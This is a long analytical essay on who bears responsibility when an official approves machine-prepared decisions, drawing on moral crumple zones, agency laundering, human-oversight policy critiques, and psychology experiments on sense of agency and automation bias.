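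Hamilton thought that even an executive who answers for his own acts would use a council as "a cloak to his faults." A director could use an AI system's recommendation in the same way. A councillor could contradict the governor in public, but investigators of software need its records and someone who can interpret them. Defenders of the view can reply that the director, not the contractor, signed the order, so the public still knows whom to question first. That reply does not settle whether the director deserves the blame.

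### Signing without knowing

The view also assumes that the approver knows enough to choose differently. Naumov and Tao give the example of Alice, who holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob, who picks without knowing which is which. Bob could have picked the winning straw, but it seems wrong to blame him for missing it. When people lack information, Naumov and Tao count them as responsible only if they knew how to prevent the outcome, which they call epistemic responsibility. They prove that this standard leaves no responsibility gap if, in every course of events, somebody at some point knows how to secure either result. Some arrangements without such a person also avoid gaps.

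The director knows that refusing to approve the list will keep payments going. But the agency also wants to stop payments to people who don't qualify, so the director can go wrong by approving a bad list or rejecting a good one. If the two look the same on screen, the director is in Bob's position.

A director who could have checked the names first but didn't has a much weaker excuse, and Thompson would probably call the ignorance negligent. If 400 of the 4,000 names are wrong, comparing a random 30 with reliable records would reveal at least one mistake about 96% of the time. Similarly, Rule 11 requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry, so they cannot excuse themselves by not looking.

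Penalties that depend on what the signer knew can have the opposite effect, because people can avoid them by not finding out. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face trial for false certification under Sarbanes-Oxley. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him.

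A director who has one evening to approve the order and no access to the claimants' records cannot check even 30 names, but can still refuse to certify them. Thompson recommends describing outcomes specifically when assigning responsibility. On that approach, the director is responsible for vouching for names that nobody had checked, though perhaps not for the mistakes themselves.

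## The view that what matters is where blame lands

On a third view, how institutions use approvers matters more than what approvers feel when they sign. A minister who needs somebody to dismiss may not care whether the director is responsible for the mistakes or only for vouching for unchecked names. An agency can present the director as the person who should have caught the mistakes, or it can blame the software and leave its own decisions unexplained. In either case, the director's sense of responsibility does not settle who has to answer for the mistakes.

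### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people who operate automated systems to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, because the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had limited control. Elish thinks this can happen by accident as well as on purpose.

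One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve opened and then jammed, and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because a worker had left a valve closed after a routine test two days earlier. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, and the operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

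The operators made the accident much worse, but other people had created the conditions for it. Designers had left the crucial reading out of the control room. Managers had told staff to test valves in a way that saved time and money, and kept the reactor running even though the pipe had caused trouble for weeks. Less than two weeks after the meltdown, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error." A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but concluded that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

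Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so control passed to the pilots, without the usual automatic protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, which makes a stall worse. Another tried to push it down, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back.

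Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but nobody had yet replaced the ones on this plane. The French investigators listed several causes, including feedback from the cockpit systems and the crew's training. American news outlets focused on the pilots. A CNN report that Elish considers typical attributed the crash to the crew's "total loss of cognitive control" and did not mention the sensor problem until its second half.

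Elish finds the same mismatch between control and responsibility in both accidents. Designers, managers and machines shared control of the reactor and the aircraft, but responsibility stayed with the people at the controls. US aviation rules have for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles. Under certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed. Elish argues that both systems performed as designed, so the fault appeared to lie with the human operators rather than the technology. This argument fits the aircraft better than the reactor, where a jammed valve helped cause the accident.

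Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The machine's display indicated that it had not delivered the dose, and technicians could only learn otherwise if a patient reported pain. The press blamed the computer, and many lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the fault, and Elish suggests that moral crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident. The comparison also suggests that operators attract blame only if they seem to have had some control, as officials do when they sign an approval.

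Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often operators take blame that belongs to others. Her operators were also reacting to alarms in an emergency that had already begun, whereas the director can read the file before anything happens.

### Agency laundering

People in charge can also use a machine to avoid explaining themselves. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, start from the idea that being morally responsible for something means owing others an explanation of one's reasons. They imagine a university department chair who wants to abolish a subfield but fears the anger of the colleagues who teach it. She has the power to abolish it alone, but she instead appoints a committee whose members she knows will do it, and tells anyone who complains that the committee decided. She has mixed her own decision with a respectable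 process, much as a criminal mixes illegal cash with the income of a legal business.

On their definition, a person or organisation launders its agency when all of these conditions hold:

1. It is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. It gives another person, process or system a causal role in that area.
3. It claims or implies that this other party has morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
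4. It thereby obscures how far its own actions caused the results.
5. Because of this, it fails to account adequately for events that it is responsible for.

The last condition distinguishes laundering from honest delegation. Suppose the chair appoints a committee because she believes departments should govern themselves democratically. She may still be able to predict the result, and her part in it may still be hard to see. But she only has to explain her decision to delegate, and she can do so truthfully.

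Their government example is the Houston school district, which set out in 2012 to improve teaching by firing its least effective teachers. It identified them with EVAAS, a proprietary system that estimates each teacher's contribution to students' test results. In the first three years, the district "exited" between 20% and 25% of the teachers rated ineffective. Teachers could not check how the system had produced their scores. The district would not correct a mistake even if somebody found one, because it would have to pay to reanalyze every teacher, which might change all the other scores. The teachers sued, and in 2017 a federal court sided with them on their right to a fair procedure.

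The district was responsible for hiring and firing, used EVAAS in those decisions, and defended the system as a reliable measure of student progress. Rubel and colleagues object that a student's progress is not the same as a teacher's contribution to it. The American Statistical Association had pointed out in 2014 that most studies found that teachers have only a marginal effect on such test scores. By talking about student progress, the district obscured its choice to fire people over results largely outside their control. It told them they were losing their jobs for being ineffective, which Rubel and colleagues think was probably not true. The district had no good grounds for that explanation because the scores were unreliable, though unreliable scores do not show that the teachers were effective either.

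Rubel and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the case of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to crimes related to a drive-by shooting. The judge saw a report with results from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It rated Loomis high risk, and the judge gave him a sentence in the maximum range. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had given independent reasons for it. The court also prohibited judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues think this keeps the judge answerable for the sentence. If the judge had written only that he agreed with the score, they would have called it laundering.

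Rubel and colleagues leave open whether someone can launder their agency unintentionally, though their definition seems to allow it. Leaders who sincerely believe a system is neutral could meet all five conditions in the definition. So could a manufacturer that says it could not have foreseen an injury because its machine-learning system was too opaque. Rubel and colleagues suspect that some apparent gaps in responsibility are really excuses of this kind.

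### One order, several explanations

A moral crumple zone moves blame down to the person nearest the machine, while agency laundering moves scrutiny away from the institution. One system can do both. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, point out that an institution can also launder its agency through a person rather than technology, by putting a human in the loop and letting that person's part in the outcome hide its own. They cite Ben Wagner, who describes systems in which people have too little time or training to make good decisions, and so "have responsibility but little agency."

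Suppose the leaders of the benefits agency learned from a trial run that the system would wrongly list several hundred people, and adopted it anyway to save money. They gave the director one evening to review each list and no access to the claimants' records. When the payments stop, they can give a different explanation to each person who asks.

| Who asks | The agency's answer | What the answer leaves out |
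|---|---|---|
| A claimant whose money has stopped | The system found that you no longer qualify | The leaders knew about the system's mistakes |
| A judge hearing a challenge to automated decisions | An official approved every termination | The official could not see the records |
| An inquiry, after newspapers report the mistakes | The director should have caught them | The leaders set the deadline |

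The first answer launders the leaders' agency through the software, and the second through the director. The third also makes the director a moral crumple zone. Each answer is hard to challenge because it is at least partly true, but none explains why the leaders accepted several hundred mistakes.

The director may hear the third answer too late to do anything about it. Elish observes that people regard automation as safer than humans until something goes wrong, and then regard humans as safer. In 1986 a newspaper quoted an aviation expert as saying that the new Airbus A320 would protect its passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot." The leaders may likewise assure the director that the system is more accurate than any caseworker, and then ask after a scandal why the director trusted it.

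### Oversight that protects the system

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring human oversight, in which a person must review the machine's output or be able to override it. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes this as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector AI policy. On the view that what matters is where blame lands, this requirement can make things worse.

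In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem legitimate without fixing them. An agency can answer criticism of a system by pointing to the human who reviews its output, and if the system causes harm, the blame falls on front-line staff instead of the leaders who adopted it. One of his examples is a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false facial-recognition match. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before adopting the algorithm.

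Green also disagrees with Rubel and colleagues about the Loomis case. He thinks the Wisconsin court's restrictions create a false sense of security, because judges may not be able to use the scores in the limited way the court requires. Both could be right, since Rubel and colleagues ask whether judges must explain their sentences, while Green asks whether oversight works. Rubel and colleagues accept that a judge might unknowingly invent reasons for a conclusion that came from the software. The director could likewise write a paragraph of reasons for each termination after the system had in effect made the decision.

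Green's criticism assumes that the human is there to catch mistakes, but policymakers may want one for other reasons. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles. A human might correct errors or bias, take over when the system breaks down, give reasons for decisions, show respect for the people affected, or slow the process down. A human might also preserve a human job, help people deal with the system, or simply show that the authorities have done something. The remaining role is accountability, which ranges from having real authority over a decision to being what Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge," someone who bears legal and moral liability without being able to affect the outcome.

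These roles require very different things from an agency. To correct mistakes, the director needs the claimants' records and enough time to read them. To slow the process down, the director needs only permission to take longer. An agency that wants a liability sponge needs only a name on the form. A rule that requires "human review" without stating its purpose lets the agency choose the least demanding role.

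Crootof and colleagues show that the law can reward that choice. If courts hold the last person involved liable, a system's designers benefit from having someone in that position, even someone who can't change the result. Involving a human also helps protect American government decisions from procedural challenges like the one in Houston. In the European Union, some data protection duties apply only to "solely automated" decisions, which gives organisations a reason to add a person. Under official guidance, someone who routinely applies the machine's output without influencing the result does not count, but an outsider may struggle to prove that an official did this.

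### How expected blame affects refusal

Directors who expect to take the blame for a bad list have a selfish reason to refuse it, whatever they feel about the claimants. That reason is weaker if they expect people to blame the system. Suppose a director thinks there is a 10% chance of a scandal over the list, and that taking the blame for one would be 50 times as bad for them as the trouble caused by refusing. If people would certainly blame the director for a scandal, the expected harm to the director from approving is five times the harm from refusing. If there is only a 10% chance that they would, the expected harm from approving is half the harm from refusing.

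Officials could therefore refuse more often when blame is distributed unfairly than when it is distributed fairly. A director who knows that the leaders are looking for a scapegoat might insist on seeing the records before signing anything. This is an inference from incentives, because none of these works measures whether expected blame changes how often officials refuse.

Even if the inference is right, fear of blame makes directors avoid scandals, and harm doesn't always cause a scandal. If the people on the list are unlikely to complain or to interest a newspaper, a director worried only about blame has little reason to protect them. Such a director also has little reason to stop a cruel but lawful order that contains no mistakes, since an inquiry may find no fault with it. Sally Yates refused to defend the travel ban even though refusing put her job at risk, whereas a self-interested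 official would probably have defended it.

Directors can also protect themselves without refusing. They can ask for a written instruction, as British accounting officers do, or have the contractor certify the list. Or they can follow the system's recommendation every time and later say they relied on an approved tool. A director who wrongly overrules the system has no such excuse, so fear of blame may also lead directors to approve more.

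An agency that praises the AI system beforehand and blames the director afterwards has a scapegoat, but it has given the director no reason to refuse approval. After one director loses their job this way, others may become more cautious, or only people who do not worry about being blamed may apply for the post.

### Ordinary accountability

A director has the authority to stop the order and is paid accordingly, so blaming the director when the order goes wrong may look like ordinary accountability. Hamilton wanted this accountability from a single executive. Excusing approvers because they used a machine would give every official a new way to escape blame. Elish accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, because machines can't answer to society in the same way, but she objects that "human error" usually refers to the operator's mistakes and not the designer's.

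Crootof and colleagues suggest that blaming the human may be legitimate, but only if that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A director who can strike out individual names, open the claimants' records, understand the system's reasons and take a week over the list meets this standard. A director who has one evening and no records doesn't meet it, at least for the individual mistakes. The power to refuse must also be real. Directors have little of it if the agency demotes them for missing the deadline, even if the system lets them reject the list.

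The standard does not settle every case. Elish thinks the Air France pilots had enough information to recover from the stall, but the design of the aircraft had made it hard for them to use it. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated planes and had little practice at flying by hand. Someone could reasonably blame them, the airline that trained them, or both. A director who has approved a thousand accurate lists is in a similar position, with full formal authority but out of practice at finding mistakes.

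Crootof and colleagues point out that even someone who deserves blame can serve as a moral crumple zone if blaming that person shields those who designed, bought or deployed the system. An inquiry into the benefits order could fault both the director, for failing to check a sample of names, and the leaders, for adopting a system they knew would make hundreds of mistakes. If it faults only the director, the agency can appoint a new one and send the next list through the same system.

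## Experiments on the sense of agency under automation and orders

People disagree about what the director feels when approving the benefits order, whoever takes the blame for it. Psychologists have tested parts of that disagreement in the laboratory, often by measuring people's sense of agency, which is how far they feel that they caused an outcome. In some experiments, a machine did most of the work before the participant acted. In others, someone else made the decision, or the participant made it and left a person or a machine to carry it out. The director is in all of these positions at once, approving a machine's list because a minister wants savings and starting a payment system with a click.

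### Measuring agency in milliseconds

Researchers can ask people how much control or responsibility they felt, but people may give the answer they think they ought to give. Many researchers therefore add an indirect measure called intentional binding. People tend to judge the interval between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it was, and researchers treat a stronger tendency as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. A typical experiment works like this:

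1. The participant presses a key at a moment of their own choosing.
2. A tone sounds after a delay that varies from trial to trial, such as 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds (ms).
3. The participant estimates the delay, often on a scale from 0 to 1,000 ms.
4. The researcher subtracts the estimate from the true delay. If the tone came after 500 ms and the participant says 400, the score is 100 ms.
5. After dozens of trials, the researcher compares the average with the average from another condition, such as one in which the participant did not act or did not choose the action.

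The comparison is necessary because people underestimate short delays even when they have not acted. Spaccasassi, Cenka and colleagues (2023), in *Sense of agency predicts severity of moral judgments*, tested 70 people online. Participants judged the delay between a button press on the screen and a tone to be 205 ms too short on average when they pressed the button with a mouse click, and 164 ms too short when the button went down by itself. The binding effect was the difference, 41 ms.

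*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes an older method in which participants watch a clock hand that goes round about every two and a half seconds. They report where the hand was when they pressed the key or heard the tone. When binding occurs, they place the press too late and the tone too early, so the two seem closer together.

### An aircraft with four levels of automation

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used binding to study automation. They tested 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none with particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. Each participant supervised a simulated flight. When another aircraft appeared on the route, a new heading had to be chosen, entered with a scroll wheel and engaged with a button. The computer always detected the other aircraft, and the researchers varied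 how much of the remaining work it did.

| Automation level | Chooses the heading | Enters the heading | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| 2 | Computer | Participant | Participant |
| 3 | Computer | Computer | Participant |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A message then indicated whether the manoeuvre had worked. It came 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms after the button press, and the participant estimated the delay. At the fourth level, participants didn't press a button, so they estimated the delay from a light and a sound that marked the engagement. After nine trials at each level, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

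With each increase in automation, participants judged the delay to be longer, which implies a weaker sense of agency, and rated their own causal role lower. The level of automation significantly affected time estimates only at the two longer delays, not at 750 ms.

The third level most resembles an approver's job, because the computer prepares everything and nothing happens until the participant presses the button. Participants made the same press at the first three levels, so the movement cannot explain why binding weakened between them. The work they did before pressing had changed. This supports the view that machine preparation weakens the approver's connection to the result.

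The support is limited, partly because there were 13 participants. Choosing and entering a heading also kept people busier than only pressing a button, which might have affected their sense of time. The lower ratings are unsurprising, since participants did contribute less. Berberian and colleagues also never had another person prepare the manoeuvre, so the weaker binding could come from delegating the work to anyone.

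### Acting under orders

Approvers often act on a decision that someone above them has already made. Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, studied how following orders affects the sense of agency. Volunteers could earn money by pressing a key that gave another volunteer a painful electric shock or took money from them. They chose freely in one condition and followed an experimenter's orders in the other. Under orders, volunteers felt less responsible and showed weaker intentional binding, and their brains responded less to the tone that followed each press.

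*Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) gives the average estimates from one of those earlier experiments as 367 ms when volunteers chose freely and 426 ms when they obeyed. The order made the interval seem 59 ms longer, although the movement and its result were the same. The finding does not settle whether people who follow orders deserve less blame. Discover's *Milgram Revisited* quotes one of the researchers, Patrick Haggard, as saying that society must choose its rules through its law.

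People who work in a hierarchy may react differently from civilian volunteers. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) compared 38 junior officer cadets with 39 civilian students. The civilians showed weaker binding under orders, as in the earlier work. The cadets' binding was already weak when they chose freely, so it did not drop under orders. In a second study, 27 privates also showed no drop under orders, while 30 senior cadets had stronger binding than the privates when free to choose but lost it when they obeyed.

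The researchers suggest that officer training, with its emphasis on accountability, may strengthen the sense of agency. They compared different people at different stages, so they cannot show that training caused the difference. However, junior cadets who later left had a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed, which counts against the idea that the army retains people with a stronger sense of agency. If civil servants resemble the privates, years of carrying out other people's decisions might weaken their sense of agency before their office introduces any AI.

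Orders do not always weaken binding. In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (Caspar, Beyer and colleagues, 2021), 25 volunteers did the shock task inside a brain scanner. Their binding averaged 73 ms when they chose freely and 74 ms under orders. Another 25 did the task at an ordinary computer, and their binding fell slightly under orders, from 192 ms to 176 ms. Within the scanner group, people who kept more of their binding under orders tended to have more activity in part of the medial frontal gyrus, a region the researchers link to voluntary control.

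Caspar and colleagues think participants in the scanner may have felt less pressure to obey because the experimenter and the victim were in another room. Milgram's participants likewise disobeyed more often when the experimenter gave orders by telephone. A director who knows the minister's wishes only from a file might feel similarly little pressure. But binding was much weaker overall in the scanner group, so orders had less room to reduce it. Participants' average rating of their own responsibility still fell by more than 60% under orders, so the orders did affect them even though their time estimates did not change.

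### Giving the order

The director follows an order and, by approving the file, gives one to a payment system. If people who obey feel less agency, the people who command them might feel more. Caspar and colleagues tested this in the 2018 study with 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. In one condition, the commander told the agent whether to shock the victim, and both earned five cents for each shock. In the other, the agent decided and the commander watched.

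Agents judged the delay to be 437 ms when they chose and 487 ms when they obeyed. Commanders judged it to be 477 ms when they gave the orders and 475 ms when they only watched. By the binding measure, agents felt less agency over the shocks when they obeyed, while commanders felt about the same whether they gave the orders or watched.

The commanders had spoken their orders, but binding may depend on moving one's own hand. So in a second experiment, with another 33 women, commanders pressed a key that displayed the order on the agent's screen, and estimated the delay from their own press. Their binding was no stronger when the agent had to obey than when the agent could ignore the order. But this delay included the agent's reaction time, which made it longer and more variable than the delays agents judged.

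In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) later made the task more like a modern chain of command in two ways. They had some orders go to a simple robot, which pressed the button in place of a person, and they added an intermediary role, in which the participant relayed the experimenter's order to a human agent without making the decision. In the 28 people whose time estimates they could use, binding did not differ between commanders and intermediaries, or between commanders of a human and commanders of a robot.

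What participants said about their own responsibility was very different. The table gives the average ratings from both papers, where 100% means fully responsible.

| Participant's role | 2018, experiment 1 | 2018, experiment 2 | 2022, study 1 | 2022, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides and presses the key | 89% | 83% | – | – |
| Decides and orders a person to press it | 82% | 90% | 81% | 76% |
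| Decides and orders a robot to press it | – | – | 82% | 86% |
| Relays someone else's order | – | – | 56% | 56% |
| Presses the key under orders | 41% | 37% | – | – |

People who made the decision felt responsible whether or not they carried it out. In 2018, Caspar and colleagues suspected that commanders reported responsibility because they knew they should feel it. But binding may depend more on carrying out an action, and stated responsibility more on deciding on it. Participants rated their felt responsibility directly, so the ratings are probably the more relevant measure for an approver, despite being biased.

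The robot result gives some support to the view that a lone approver carries more responsibility. In the second 2022 study, participants felt more responsible when a robot carried out their order than when a person did, possibly because they could share responsibility with a person but not with a machine. The first study found no clear difference. In addition, the robot only carried out decisions, whereas the benefits agency's system picks the names. If the director sees the list as a proposal to decide on, the commander's rating of about 80% is the better guide. If the director feels that the system or the minister has already decided, the intermediary's 56% is closer.

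The same researchers scanned participants' brains while they watched the victim's hand receive the shock. In the 23 people with usable scans, brain activity did not differ detectably between commanders and intermediaries. Both groups showed less activity in some regions linked to empathy and to perceiving other people than volunteers in an earlier experiment who had chosen and delivered the shocks themselves. This comparison is between different people in different experiments, and only intermediaries differed clearly from the earlier volunteers on a measure designed to detect responses to others' pain. Still, the lower activity fits Cummings's worry that people who authorise harm from a distance respond to it less.

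### Telling a computer to act

In *Action and perception in social contexts*, Pfister and colleagues had a leader press a key to prompt a follower to press another key. Leaders showed binding for the follower's response, but neither leaders nor followers showed it for the final effect. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) replaced the follower with a computer.

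In the more realistic of the two online experiments, participants either chose a direction with an arrow key or pressed the space bar to let the computer choose at random. A synthetic voice then said "left" or "right", and a character in a simple game moved that way to win or lose points. The 47 people in the analysis judged the interval between their key press and the voice to be about 42 ms shorter than it was, after adjustment for the length of the delay, which is a sign of binding. They showed no binding for the interval between the voice and the movement. Whether the participant or the computer chose the direction made no difference to either result. An earlier experiment with 35 people, in which a beep came between the key press and the voice, also found no binding for the final movement.

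Choosing did affect what participants said afterwards. They mostly judged that they had caused the movement when they had picked its direction, and that they had not when they had pressed the space bar. An approver who clicks through a list unread is similar to someone pressing the space bar, though the director can read the names first. The missing binding is weaker evidence, because the second interval started with the computer's voice rather than the participant's own action. Didion and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to systems with serious consequences.

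### Choosing from a machine's shortlist

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to approval. They recruited 274 people online to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second flights. In each flight, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and a sound signalled the participant to take over. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

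A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. The researchers designed the system to be accurate, so the correct action was always available until the tenth flight, when every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

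Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than those in any other group. They also felt less strongly that they had caused the crash and said they knew less about why it had happened. A second option was enough to avoid the drop, since participants with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. Participants with one option also decided faster and more accurately than the rest, as expected, because the system had removed every wrong answer.

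The one-option group accepted less responsibility but did not clearly assign more to anyone else. Ratings of the developer's responsibility were similar in all four groups. The paper's abstract reports no change in ratings of the AI system's responsibility, but its results include a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups.

If the director can only approve or reject the whole list of 4,000 names, the choice resembles the one-option group's. A director who can strike out individual names has more options, and on these results might feel as responsible as someone with unrestricted choice. That supports the single-approver view, but being the only human involved is not enough to make someone feel fully responsible. Everyone in the experiment oversaw the drone alone, and those who could only accept or reject still felt less responsible.

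The tenth flight also showed that people can feel responsible for something they could not have prevented. No available action would have saved the drone, but participants with several options did not know that. An agency could make a director feel responsible in the same way by offering choices that make no difference. Faas and colleagues warn designers against doing this.

Participants rarely rejected every action. Faas and colleagues report that they did so in 44 of 2,800 decisions, although the figures for the four groups add up to 50. This does not show that people would approve whatever a machine proposed, because the system was right for nine flights out of ten and rejecting everything could not rescue the drone. To test whether feeling less responsible makes people approve more bad actions, researchers would need a system that sometimes recommends bad actions and participants who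 can prevent harm by rejecting them.

### Whether binding measures agency at all

Some researchers doubt that intentional binding has much to do with intention. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites newer experiments that found binding just as strong without an intended action, and others in which intention had only a small effect. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* proposes instead that people judge two events as closer together when they believe that one caused the other. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* describes research that supports this causal account, and adds that attention and predictability may also affect binding.

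On the causal account, the aircraft experiment might show only that participants saw their button press as a smaller part of what resolved the conflict. The shock experiments are harder to explain that way. Caspar and colleagues argue in the 2021 paper that the difference must come from the choice, because participants made the same movement, with the same predictable result, whether they chose or obeyed. The second 2018 experiment also ruled out the objection that an order might distract people as an extra event, because agents saw an instruction on the screen even when they were free to ignore it.

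The effects are small. In the 2018 experiments, orders lengthened agents' estimates by 50 ms and 41 ms, and in the 2021 group outside the scanner, they reduced binding by 16 ms. One person's estimation errors in the 2021 study typically varied by more than 150 ms from trial to trial. Researchers can detect the effects by averaging over many trials, but nobody could use them to tell whether a particular director felt responsible for a particular order.

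There is also little evidence that binding predicts moral behaviour. Spaccasassi and colleagues found that people who underestimated delays more after their own clicks judged other people's accidental harms more harshly (correlation 0.32). They found no such link with the binding score itself, which compares delay estimates after those clicks with estimates from trials in which the button moved by itself. Judging a stranger's accident is also different from refusing to cause harm oneself.

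### From a keypress to a government order

Binding works only over short intervals. Caspar and colleagues note that changes in agency stop affecting time estimates once the result comes more than about four seconds after the action. The benefits payments, by contrast, stop overnight, and a legal memo may affect people months after its author finishes it.

A lawyer who spends a week on a memo reads the cases, tries out arguments and drops some of them, and may come to feel that the conclusion is hers. If she instead approves an AI-written memo in ten minutes, she skips most of that work. The aircraft experiment suggests that this work matters, because even a few seconds of choosing and entering a heading strengthened participants' connection to the result. But a week of work could also create a sense of responsibility through things a time estimate does not measure, such as pride or doubts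 that come up while writing. It could also make the lawyer less willing to abandon a bad memo.

The participants had much less at stake than an official does. Apart from the cadets and privates, they were mostly students, laboratory staff or people recruited online. The shocks were mildly painful, the victims had agreed to them, and the commanders and agents in the 2018 study knew they would also take a turn as the victim. The drone and the game character were not real, and no participant risked a career by refusing. Serious harm might make an official feel more responsible than these volunteers did, or give the official a stronger motive to shift responsibility to someone else.

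With those limits, the results support part of the view that machine preparation weakens felt responsibility. People felt less agency when they did less of the work, and felt less responsible when someone or something else left them no choice. But the experiments give little reason to think that a machine weakens felt responsibility more than a human colleague does. Experiments comparing a robot with a person found no difference in binding, and in one study participants reported more responsibility with the robot. In the tests of chains of command, a computer follower produced much the same pattern as a human one. An approver's distance from the decision may matter more than whether software or staff created that distance.

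The experiments barely tested the view that what matters is who gets blamed, because participants faced no inquiry or punishment. The closest test is a comparison between two experiments in the 2018 paper. In the first, the victim could see who had decided on each shock, and agents who were free to choose gave an average of 29 shocks in 60 trials. In the second, the victim could not tell whether the agent or the commander had decided, and free agents gave an average of 36. Caspar and colleagues speculate that agents hid behind the commander's instruction. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but the result fits the idea that people behave worse when nobody can trace a decision to them.

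### Agency and refusal

A few of these experiments also recorded whether people refused. In the 2022 studies, 10 of 40 intermediaries and 10 of 48 refused to relay at least some of the orders to shock. Intermediaries gave lower ratings of responsibility than commanders, but this did not stop a sizeable minority from protecting the victim.

Refusing may not strengthen people's sense of agency, either. In the second 2018 experiment, agents who could ignore the commander did so about a third of the time. Their estimates were somewhat shorter when they refused to give a shock than when they gave one against instructions, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study, found that military officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed, even when they did so to spare the victim.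 The paper suggests that disobeying may be a more complex decision for cadets, one they do not take full authorship of.

In the drone experiment, the group that felt least responsible rejected the system's proposals most often, in 22 of about 700 decisions, compared with 6 to 11 in each of the other groups. These numbers are small, and people with only one option had to reject it if they did not want to follow the system. But if feeling less responsible always made people more compliant, one would expect this group to have rejected the fewest proposals.

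## Whether approvers notice errors in machine-prepared work

Participants in the drone experiment heard a sound whenever a flight ran into trouble, but the director approving the benefits order gets no such signal. If the list includes a claimant who still qualifies, the director can refuse to stop her payments on that ground only after noticing the mistake.

Researchers divide the mistakes that automation bias causes into errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing what the machine did not flag). The director would make an error of commission by following the system's advice to end a claimant's payments when the claimant's file shows that she qualifies. The director would make an error of omission by overlooking a medical letter in the file because the system's summary left it out.

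### Missed events in a flight simulator

Much of the early research on these errors concerned aviation. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Skitka describes the method in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target on a screen. They also had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this half that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

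Each student faced 100 events in a little over an hour. Some students had an aid, which failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction six times. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time, although the correct readings were on the same screen.

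The 41% measures failure to notice fairly directly, because the researchers counted any button press as a response, even a wrong one. The 65% is harder to interpret, because some students may never have looked at the gauges, while others may have looked and believed the aid instead. Jovchevski and colleagues call not looking "weak automation bias" and treat it as a form of negligence.

Students with the aid still performed better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A benefits agency could likewise make fewer mistakes after adopting a system, while its director becomes worse at catching the ones that remain.

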